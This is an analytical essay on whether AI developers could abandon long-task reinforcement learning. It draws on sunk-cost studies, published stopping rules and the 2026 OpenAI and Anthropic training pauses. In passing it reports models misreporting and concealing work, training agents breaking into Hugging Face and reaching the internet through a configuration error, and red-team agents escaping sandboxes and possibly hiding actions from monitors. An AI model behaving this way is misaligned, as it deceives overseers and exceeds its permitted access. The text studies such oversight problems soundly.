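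Even at 88 per cent, the conclusion would be that long-task RL tends to produce models that misreport their work, not that the tendency is incurable. If rewarding accurate reports as well as finished tasks removed the tendency, a developer could change that part of its training approach and keep its scaling strategy. The developer would have to question the strategy if the fault became harder to remove as models grew more capable.

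### What the published stopping rules would stop

Most leading developers have published rules for when they would stop. Each rule has a trigger, the evidence that puts it into effect, and an object, the work that then stops.

METR, a research institute that tests what AI systems can do, counts 12 companies with safety policies, most of which compare a model's test results with a list of dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that Anthropic uses its thresholds to decide when "a model has become sufficiently advanced" to need stronger protection. Such thresholds concern what one model can do, whereas a fault in the training approach concerns how models tend to behave. An approach could therefore keep producing dishonest models without any of them reaching a threshold.

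OpenAI's framework has two thresholds in each area of danger, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. The framework refers to models and "covered systems", but doesn't specify whether the halt extends to other models made the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose letter to three companies thezvi reprints, took the halt as a promise to pause all AI development. OpenAI applied its precautions mainly to Astra, after deciding on 7 August 2026 that the model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but announced an update eleven days after the decision. Most of the existing text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI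 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's framework considers a model's behaviour when judging its safeguards. To show that a dangerous model is safe to use, the company can argue that the model has shown few signs of deception. If the model turns out to undermine its safeguards, they must be strong enough to withstand that, so evidence of misconduct raises the standard for that model. A favourable result can also apply to later models, since a model derived from one that did not reach the High threshold ordinarily needs no new safety measures. The framework has no matching rule that a fault in one model counts against the next.

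One of OpenAI's thresholds does measure the process of making models. The company would treat AI self-improvement as Critical if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasted several months. But the threshold measures only speed, so an approach that produced faulty models slowly would not meet it.

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, focuses on individual training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already have to write them. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before any frontier RL run continues, but admits that it can't yet match the rigour of those industries. According to IT之家, senior managers such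 as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have a veto, and a run would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge an urgent alert in time. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

These guidelines could still help a developer use evidence from one model when judging the next. In thezvi's outline, they include reviewing earlier runs and looking for the root cause of each incident. IT之家 adds that the developer should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model to produce data or grade answers, so that it can remove the effects. A chief scientist who saw the same root cause three times could veto every further run, which would halt the approach in practice. But the outline doesn't require such a veto, and some of the managers who can veto runs do work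 that depends on them.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The pledge covered scaling itself, although the trigger was still a shortfall in safeguards. A later version, quoted in the 2025 edition of *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, calls for an "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic toned down the pause pledge, according to Axios. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk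 does not meaningfully rise. Under such a clause, a company's response to a fault depends partly on its competitors, who may have the same fault.

Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in the LessWrong comparison, leaves more to judgement. When a model reaches an alert threshold, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Object |
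|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A model reaches a Critical ability before OpenAI has specified the safeguards | "Further development" |
| OpenAI's safety cases, September 2026 | A manager rejects the case, or staff miss an urgent alert | The RL run |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Scaling outstrips the company's safety procedures | Scaling, or the release of new models |
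| Meta's pledge, 2025 | A model reaches critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | Development |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A model reaches an alert threshold | Whatever the response plan covers |
| OpenAI's shared limits, November 2026 | Developers cannot show enough safeguards at an agreed threshold | More powerful systems |

The last row comes closest to a rule about the training approach. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards before building systems beyond an agreed level of ability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI chose this criterion because it had found that monitoring gets harder as models improve, which is a claim about where the whole approach is heading.

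The proposed metric combines perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The metric could therefore miss much of the progress in long-task RL unless the other tests caught it.

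None of these rules specifies a result that would count against the approach itself. OpenAI does rule out one method for now. It wrote in September that nobody should pursue self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". It did not describe what would show that self-improvement can't be done safely.

A rule for stopping a training approach would need to specify a fault, a rate and a number of models. For example, a company could promise to stop long-task RL, except for experiments to find the cause, if concealment appeared in more than 0.2 per cent of monitored summaries in three successive models despite attempts to fix it. OpenAI already collects the figures for such a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would both have exceeded the 0.2 per cent limit.

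## What studies of escalation found about size, completion and level

Most experiments on whether people find larger commitments harder to abandon suggest that size alone matters little. People respond more to the share of the budget they have spent, and most of all to how close they are to finishing. So although a developer loses far more by giving up its scaling strategy than by withdrawing a single model, that difference alone may not make the strategy much harder to give up.

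### The sum spent and its share of the budget

In 1990 the management researcher Howard Garland repeated Arkes and Blumer's question about the radar-evading plane with five amounts of past spending. *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (Conlon and Garland, 1993) reports that people's willingness to continue rose in a straight line with the amount spent. This doesn't show that the amount itself caused the rise, because other things changed with it. Someone who had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget had also spent 90 per cent of it, had only $1 million left to spend and was nearly finished. Any of these could have made people more willing to continue.

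The amount already spent is the absolute sunk cost, and its share of the budget is the relative sunk cost. Garland and Newport (1991) varied the two separately in four decision problems, which they gave first to undergraduates and then to MBA students. Participants were more willing to continue when they had spent a larger share of the budget, but the absolute amount made no reliable difference. On this finding, a manager who has spent $9 million of $10 million should be more willing to continue than one who has spent $9 million of $90 million, and about as willing as one who has spent $90 million of $100 million.

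One proposed explanation is that people judge each new expense against what they have spent, so a further $1 million seems small after $9 million. If that is right, commitments as large as Anthropic's could make a $500 million training run look trivial.

Budgets can also make people stop too soon. Fennema (2008) recounts Heath's finding that undergraduates sometimes stopped investing even when the future benefits exceeded the future costs. Heath attributed this to people setting a mental budget and resisting going over it. The pressure to continue may therefore grow as the budget runs down and then weaken once it is gone. A developer that sets a budget before a training run may find it easier to stop when the run goes over budget, but may also abandon a run worth finishing.

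### Closeness to completion

Conlon and Garland tested the effects of money spent and progress made separately. In their first experiment, 582 business students played the president of a company with a $10 million budget for a material that would hide submarines from sonar. Some read that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and others read nothing about spending. Separately, some read that the project was 10, 50 or 90 per cent complete, and others read nothing about progress. Half learned that a competitor had a better product and half that it had a worse one. The students then gave the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they would authorise the next $1 million.

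The average rose from 60 per cent among students whose project was 10 per cent complete to 72 per cent among those whose project was 90 per cent complete. It did not rise or fall steadily with the amount spent (62 per cent at $1 million, 68 at $5 million and 65 at $9 million), and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Past spending seemed to matter only when the researchers asked about authorising all the remaining money. That question can't show a sunk cost effect, because students who had spent more were being asked to authorise less.

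The second experiment removed this flaw. It gave 226 students a scenario based on the original plane, with a better rival product already on sale. Some were told they had spent $1 million of a $10 million budget and others $9 million of an $18 million budget, so both groups had $9 million left. The rest were told what they had spent but not the budget. The table also shows a figure the students were not given, the cost of finishing if each percentage point of progress cost the same as before.

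| Already spent | Complete | Implied cost to finish | Average chance of spending the next $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 10% | $9m | 40% |
| $9m | 10% | $81m | 39% |
| $1m | 90% | $0.1m | 59% |
| $9m | 90% | $1m | 58% |

The amount spent again had no detectable effect. Among the students who knew their budget, it also made no difference whether they had spent 10 per cent of it or 50 per cent. Garland and Newport's participants may therefore have cared about the share spent because it indicated how close they were to finishing. Conlon and Garland suggest that completion could explain some of the earlier sunk cost results in the same way.

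The two groups at 10 per cent completion also gave almost the same answer, although the implied cost was nine times as large for one of them. They seem to have reacted to the percentage and not to the cost. The evidence for this is weak, because both projects may have looked hopeless with a better rival on the market. Conlon and Garland also admit that some of their combinations of spending and completion were extreme, since a company that has spent nine-tenths of its budget on a tenth of the work has been badly managed.

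It is harder to say whether the completion effect is a mistake. Conlon and Garland suggest that finishing replaces profit as the goal, which would be no more rational than honouring a sunk cost. But Northcraft and Neale (1986) point out that a small outlay near the end of a project with large up-front costs often brings a large return. The last $1 million, which completes a product that can be sold, is worth more than the second $1 million, which completes only a fifth of it. The students had no estimate of what the product would earn, so the experiments show that completion influenced their decisions but not that those decisions were wrong.

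The students in the first experiment also rated the threat from the competitor at 67 out of 100 when their own project was 10 per cent complete, but at 58 when it was 90 per cent complete. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. If the effect is real, a team about to release a model may take the model's faults less seriously than it would have halfway through training.

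The completion result has held up with other participants. *Too Close to Quit* (1998), a follow-up by Garland and Conlon, covered experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion again had a strong effect on their willingness to invest, while past spending did not have the usual sunk-cost effect. Conlon and Garland also cite some support from outside the laboratory, an earlier case study of Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. The organisers cancelled some buildings that had not been started because they could not be ready for the opening.

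These findings suggest that a developer could feel more pressure to continue with a single model than with the strategy behind it, at least late in training. The hypothetical developer that found false reports after eight weeks of RL had spent $460 million of a planned $500 million, or 92 per cent, and was two weeks from finishing. Going back to the week-five checkpoint would have put the project back at 80 per cent. Anthropic had spent about $26 billion on compute in the 21 months to September 2026 and had about $900 billion in commitments still to come, so it had spent about 3 per cent of the combined total.

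A scaling strategy also has no natural end, because there is always a larger model to train. Executives could give it one by setting a goal, such as a model that can do all their researchers' work. If they believed they were one or two models away from that goal, the completion effect could apply to the whole strategy. Otherwise the pressure to continue would come from individual training runs, and a company could carry on with a strategy it doubted by finishing each run it had started. It would find stopping easiest just after a release, before the next run began.

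### Clear bad news

In the first experiment, whether the rival product was better or worse had a larger effect than completion. Students were 77 per cent likely to spend the next $1 million if the rival product was worse than theirs and 54 per cent likely if it was better, a gap of 23 points. The gap between projects that were 10 and 90 per cent complete was 13 points.

People can also respond sensibly to bad news that comes with a growing loss. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), in *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which a company had already drilled between one and four dry wells. Although each dry well added to the sunk cost, the geologists became less willing to drill again as the number rose. Students who answered similar questions showed the same tendency, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The geologists presumably understood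 better what a dry well implied about the next one.

Like a dry well, a faulty model costs money and provides evidence about the next attempt. But geologists can draw on the records of many wells, and a dry hole is hard to dispute. AI developers have trained far fewer frontier models and can often find a cause for a fault that is specific to one model. Their expertise may therefore protect them less against escalation than it protected the geologists.

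### How strong the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large average effect, though results varied more between experiments than chance would explain. The effect was stronger in scenarios about information technology, possibly because software is hard to inspect, so a manager can believe for a long time that it is nearly finished.

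Pooling the experiments does not solve the problem that Conlon and Garland identified. If spending and completion rose together in most of them, the average combines the two effects, however many participants it covers. The large figure is therefore good evidence that people persist with projects that have used up most of their budget, but it provides little evidence about whether a $50 billion commitment makes people more reluctant to quit than a $500 million one.

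Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, avoided the difficulty by using a choice with nothing to complete. Participants worked at a task to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was better in every respect. Only attachment to the first lottery could make someone refuse, and 23 per cent did. About a third of the refusals came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. The remaining refusers, roughly 15 per cent of participants, seem to have kept the first lottery because they had worked for it. The sunk cost effect is real, but most participants did not show it. A company might avoid it or suffer badly from it, depending on who makes the decision.

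### Drug firms, a power station and memory chips

None of these experiments compared escalation at different levels, because participants decided only whether to continue one project, not whether to give up the plan that had produced it. Evidence on giving up a plan has to come from real organisations.

| Case | What was at stake | How long the organisation persisted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
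| Small drug firms | One drug, often the firm's only one | Typically one more stage of trials | Weak trial results |
| Shoreham, New York | One nuclear power station | 23 years | An agreement with the state |
| Intel | The business the company had started with | About ten years of falling market share | Losses, and a better business to move to |

Drug companies test new drugs on people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks whether a drug is safe, Phase II whether it seems to work, and Phase III whether it works in large trials. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies. They compared established firms with younger ones that had not yet developed a successful drug.

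The younger firms were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win US regulatory approval. The pattern was stronger among younger firms with a lot of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to drop it, even when that would be better for shareholders. Managers of firms with several drugs give up the weak ones more readily.

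Another explanation is that the younger firms had worse drugs. Phase I might not reveal this, since it mostly tests safety. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, stresses that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so different kinds of firm may start with different drugs. But worse drugs alone would not explain why the younger firms pushed more of them forward, or why cash made a difference. The effect of cash does fit the idea that managers persist for their own reasons, because a manager with money in the bank can continue without first persuading new investors.

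The study shows what happens when stopping one project means stopping the company. It doesn't show a sunk cost effect, because it did not measure how much each firm had already spent. An established firm that drops a drug is like a developer that withdraws one model and moves on to the next. A firm that drops its only drug is closer to a developer that gives up its scaling strategy with nothing to replace it. The same AI company can face both situations, the first when it considers withdrawing a model and the second when it considers abandoning its strategy.

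### Twenty-three years at Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear power station in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. By 1989 the cost had passed $5 billion, and the company gave up the plant before it began operating (Ross and Staw, 1993, *Organizational Escalation and Exit*). US consumer prices rose nearly fourfold over the period, so the cost rose at least seventeenfold in real terms.

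Ross and Staw use the case to support a theory that the reasons for persisting change over time. At first a company continues because the project looks profitable. As results worsen, executives want to justify their earlier decisions, and later the project becomes part of the company's identity and outside parties acquire a stake in it. An outside party, New York State, ended Shoreham through a deal in which a state agency would take over the plant for a dollar and the company won permission to raise its electricity prices. Lochbaum (2012) reports in *Fission Stories #74* that the federal regulator issued the plant's operating licence six weeks after the deal.

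Shoreham's owner could have overspent without ever treating past spending as a reason to continue. If at each review it expected to finish for another $500 million and own a station worth $1 billion, the economists' rule would be to continue. If it spent the $500 million each time without finishing, then after ten reviews it would have spent $5 billion on a station worth $1 billion, even though each decision was correct given its forecast. Its mistake would be trusting the tenth forecast after nine had failed. A company that recorded how far each earlier estimate had missed could correct the next one.

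Long Island Lighting also had a sound reason to finish that AI developers lack. A US utility recovers the cost of its power stations through the prices regulators let it charge, and regulators often refuse to let customers pay for a station that never runs. An owner that stops building might therefore lose its chance to recover past spending, which makes part of that spending an exit cost. The higher prices in the settlement weakened that reason to finish. No regulator will repay Anthropic's past training costs if it finishes a model.

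### How Intel gave up its first business

Intel abandoned something closer to a strategy. The company was founded in 1968 to make memory chips, and in the mid-1970s it held more than 80 per cent of the market for DRAM, the main kind. Japanese manufacturers then overtook it, and by 1984 its share was little more than 1 per cent. It left the DRAM business in 1985, closed factories and cut thousands of jobs.

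In a 1994 study of Intel's exit from memory chips, the management scholar Robert Burgelman found that the company's factories had largely stopped making the chips before senior executives decided to give them up. Intel allocated factory capacity by a rule that favoured the products with the highest profit per wafer, the disc of silicon on which chips are made. As prices fell for DRAM, the type of memory chip Intel made, managers followed the rule and moved capacity to microprocessors, the chips that run computers.

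The executives still found the decision hard. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, recalled spending almost a year undecided before he asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said a newcomer would get out of memory chips, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. Grove in effect applied the newcomer test for escalation.

Intel could shift to microprocessors, which it already made and which were more profitable. Without them, it might have decided to continue, and that would not necessarily have been a mistake. An AI developer would find it easier to give up scaling if it already had a business that didn't need larger models. Google and Microsoft have several such businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic can sell their existing models, but these lose value as rivals improve.

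An internal rule like Intel's could also move an AI company away from training without anyone deciding to stop. If a developer gave its chips to whichever use earned the most that month, they would usually go to serving paying customers instead of training the next model. Developers exempt training compute from that comparison because they regard training as an investment. Intel's executives likewise still regarded memory chips as central to the company after the chips stopped being profitable.

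### How far the evidence reaches AI developers

The students in these experiments risked no money, reputation or job. Conlon and Garland found that choosing the project themselves made no difference to participants, but they attribute this to their simple scenario, which probably didn't make anyone feel responsible. The experiments may therefore understate the pressure on an executive who has spent years on a project. They may also overstate it, since a real executive can ask for a better forecast and has colleagues who will object.

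Advice drawn from such experiments works only partly in practice. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested two common recommendations in a functioning organisation. Escalation fell under some conditions when different people made the first and later decisions, but lowering the risk attached to a project's failure did not reduce it. An AI company could give decisions about a troubled model to people who did not approve its training, though this may not work every time.

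The drug study is the best guide to how companies behave, because it covers many real decisions rather than one famous disaster. Drug development also resembles AI development in that expensive projects pass through stages of testing. But a drug firm can't sell a cancer drug without a regulator's approval, so a poor drug that its managers continue to develop usually fails in a later trial. Most AI developers set their own tests and decide whether a model has passed. A manager's reluctance to stop could therefore let a bad model get further through development than a bad drug would. The finding about cash is also a warning for companies that have just raised tens of billions of dollars, although a young drug firm with one candidate is in a much weaker position than Anthropic, which sells a range of models.

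Shoreham and Intel show that escalation at a high level can last a decade or two, and that it can end, but they can't show how often either happens. Researchers picked Shoreham because it went so badly wrong. Intel became famous because it got out and prospered, while companies that stayed in a declining business until they failed left fewer accounts by their executives. Neither company faced the main question for an AI developer, which is whether to give up a profitable strategy because its products may harm people. Long Island Lighting came closest, since the dispute over Shoreham centered on whether people could escape an accident, and the plant closed only because a state government stepped in.

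## What the pauses of 2026 stopped and what they left running

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or postponed parts of their training on safety grounds. Most of these pauses lasted days or weeks, and the longest with a stated length delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks. The developers decided for themselves whether to pause and when to resume, unlike in June, when a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

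| Developer and date | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, on research clusters | Varied by job; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
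| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Still in force on 30 November |

### OpenAI in July and August

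After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code on its research clusters or using internet-connected tools there. It soon opened a narrower, safer route for running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could restart. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that some training and testing of its new model, Astra, met the stricter rules, but many jobs would stay paused until staff moved them to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first.

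In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the pause to attack its own training environments to find weaknesses, and to monitor more of its work. It had also put its largest planned RL run on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI lifted the hold on the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

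OpenAI did not say when the two weeks began or when it first put the large run on hold. The hold therefore lasted at least ten days, and possibly much longer.

The company wrote that the stricter rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no sum. OpenAI did estimate the ongoing extra compute for its new monitoring system, at roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitors. Inference is the work of running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and RL involves a lot of it because the model has to attempt each task before it can earn a reward.

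The hypothetical developer spends $200 million on ten weeks of RL and earns an extra $50 million for each week its model is on sale. If half the RL compute goes to the model's attempts, monitoring them adds $20 million to every run. A two-week pause costs $100 million in delayed profit, but only once, so after five runs the developer would have spent as much on monitoring as it lost through the pause.

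The new system also creates a standing rule for small pauses. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is useful for a company worried about escalation because nobody has to argue for stopping.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get online and reach another company's chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It restarted both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

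Meanwhile, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. Some agents got out of their sandboxes, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, so finding it also helped people outside OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and concluded that the agents had no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

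OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without any internet access, and it intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. Models that learn to use the web only in simulation may be worse at using the real one, so this restriction could hurt OpenAI more than the eleven days did.

OpenAI alone judged whether the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had found several further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

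Sales and competition continued as usual. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the last full week of September, apparently while its training was paused. It had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided to cancel that model. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported, one day before OpenAI resumed training.

### Anthropic's summer pause and its delayed run

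On 31 August, Anthropic described its own summer pause in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. For several weeks it had suspended its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It had also halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners. Other training could continue.

The longer delay became public on 30 November, when Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had reached, so it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident, or suspicion of one, had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if Anthropic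 had not made enough progress by January.

Amodei described the postponement of one model, although the blog post's title suggests a halt to pretraining in general. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he added in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some, but not all, of the lost time.

Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. During the pause it was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also set up tightly restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights from theft. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a number Amodei considered typical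 of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

The staff transfers could matter more than the six weeks. Chips can switch between jobs within hours, but a researcher who has moved to security work won't be improving the next model and may not move back in January. RogerDearnaley argued in a comment under StanislavKrym's post that these moves made the announcement more than a delay.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead, assuming the rival did not slow down too. It would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he puts at most six to twelve months behind.

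The delay looks smaller when compared with how fast Anthropic was improving its models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic kept up that pace for 46 weeks of a year and made no progress in the other six, it would still advance as far as it would have in 92 weeks at the old pace. That is about 12 per cent less than it would achieve without the pause, but 77 per cent more than in the previous year.

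Anthropic also slowed the release of trained models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both to customers and inside the company. Holding a model back from staff can be the more serious step, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The scope of the pause is unclear, because Scripps News also reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

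Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any future model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. If Anthropic trained such a model every six months, the wait would add at most two weeks to every 26 weeks, or about 8 per cent. The real slowdown would be smaller, since staff could keep using the previous model.

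### What an outsider can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe a delay in starting a training run. The company had never published a start date for its next model, so the public cannot measure how long the delay was.

Even the dates it gave leave a wide range of possible planned start dates. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, Anthropic must have planned to start on 20 November or later. A planned start of 1 November would also fit "at least six weeks", since even a start on 1 January would then be nearly nine weeks late. When Amodei announced the delay, the run may therefore have been four weeks behind schedule, or it may have been due to start that same day.

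A delay for other reasons would look the same from outside. If new clusters arrived late, as some of Microsoft's did that autumn, a developer would have to wait anyway and could truthfully say it had used the time to improve security. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed the run "primarily" for security and alignment, which leaves room for lesser reasons. Electricity use would not show the difference, because a data centre that serves customers also runs its chips hard.

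The boundary between a halted run and permitted research is just as unclear. Both companies kept smaller work going, and developers prepare for every large run with many small ones. Some of Anthropic's smaller-scale research in December may have been work it would have done before pretraining anyway, in which case it lost less than six weeks.

The September pause shows that outsiders may not know when a pause has ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

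The staff transfers are easier to verify. More than a hundred people know whether they changed jobs, and some of them will eventually leave the company or talk to reporters.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's changes of pace a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, according to Fortune (2026). He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination on pace.

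Independent evaluators could do much of the checking of whether a pause happened as the company described it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. They could compare the training schedule from before a decision with the computing jobs the company ran afterwards. METR had already seen internal data at Anthropic and OpenAI, but its findings concerned Anthropic's speed and OpenAI's security weaknesses, and they don't establish whether a particular pause happened as described.

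### Customers and the share price

None of the training pauses took a model away from customers, so customers had little to react to. A late pretraining run affects them only when the finished model arrives late. The hypothetical developer needs 22 weeks to get from the start of pretraining to release. On that timetable, a model begun on 30 November would have reached customers in early May 2027, and a six-week delay would move it to mid-June. Anthropic's revenue for the last quarter of 2026 therefore can't show what the delay cost.

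The hold on general release should have a quicker effect, perhaps slower growth like that in Anthropic's third quarter. But one quarter's figures would also reflect price cuts, competitors' new products and seasonal changes in use.

Investors seemed to react at once. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. The company had been worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83, so the day's rise added roughly $260 billion to its value.

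A $260 billion rise is far too much to credit to a six-week delay for extra security work. The essay also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later, so investors had other news to trade on. Some of the rise may have been a recovery, since a sell-off in AI shares had pushed the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, into a correction, according to a headline carried by Scripps News. Funds that copy an index also have to buy shares in a large newcomer once the index admits it, regardless of the news.

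A careful estimate would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over the same hours, but even that would not separate the effect of the delay from that of the rest of the essay. The delay did not cause the collapse in share price that an executive might have feared. But Anthropic had promised to start training a larger model in January, and investors' calm about the delay may have depended on that promise. They might react differently if the company dropped the larger model. OpenAI can't be used for comparison because its shares do not trade on a public market.

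### How high the pauses reached

OpenAI's hold on its largest run and Anthropic's pretraining delay each concerned a single model. Each general-release hold, considered separately, also concerned a single model, but a hold on all new frontier models is a broader decision.

The timing made these halts easier. Conlon and Garland's participants were least willing to stop when a project was nearly complete. Anthropic's run had not started, and OpenAI described its largest run as "planned", so neither company had to abandon months of finished computation. Anthropic also did not need to leave its chips idle while it waited, because customers wanted more compute than it could supply.

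OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and eleven days covered RL on several models at once, so the company briefly suspended part of its training approach. It then returned to RL with closer monitoring and no internet access. In Lakatos's terms, it revised the protective belt and kept the core. Anthropic made changes of the same kind. Before it adopts a significant new algorithm for training, it now assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether people can still monitor models that use it.

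A pause at this level is evidence against the idea that a developer can never interrupt its main method. OpenAI did so twice within about two months, while rivals kept working. It is weaker evidence about whether a developer would give the method up, because OpenAI expected to resume each time and knew how to do the work it set itself in the meantime (patching software, isolating networks, extending monitors). The choice would be harder if a fault could not be patched.

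OpenAI wrote in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which suggests that its pause affected the scaling strategy too. Its largest run did start later than planned, but OpenAI then went ahead with it. By 30 November the company considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (*People must remain in control of the future*), even as it proposed limits on how far superintelligence should go beyond people.

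Anthropic's delay also didn't stop it from buying computing capacity. Its published commitments grew by $5.5 billion between 2 and 10 November, in the month its next run had been due to begin. Companies prepare such deals long in advance, so the increase doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic disregarded the delay. Amodei, who opposes a full stop, didn't claim that the delay covered such purchases.

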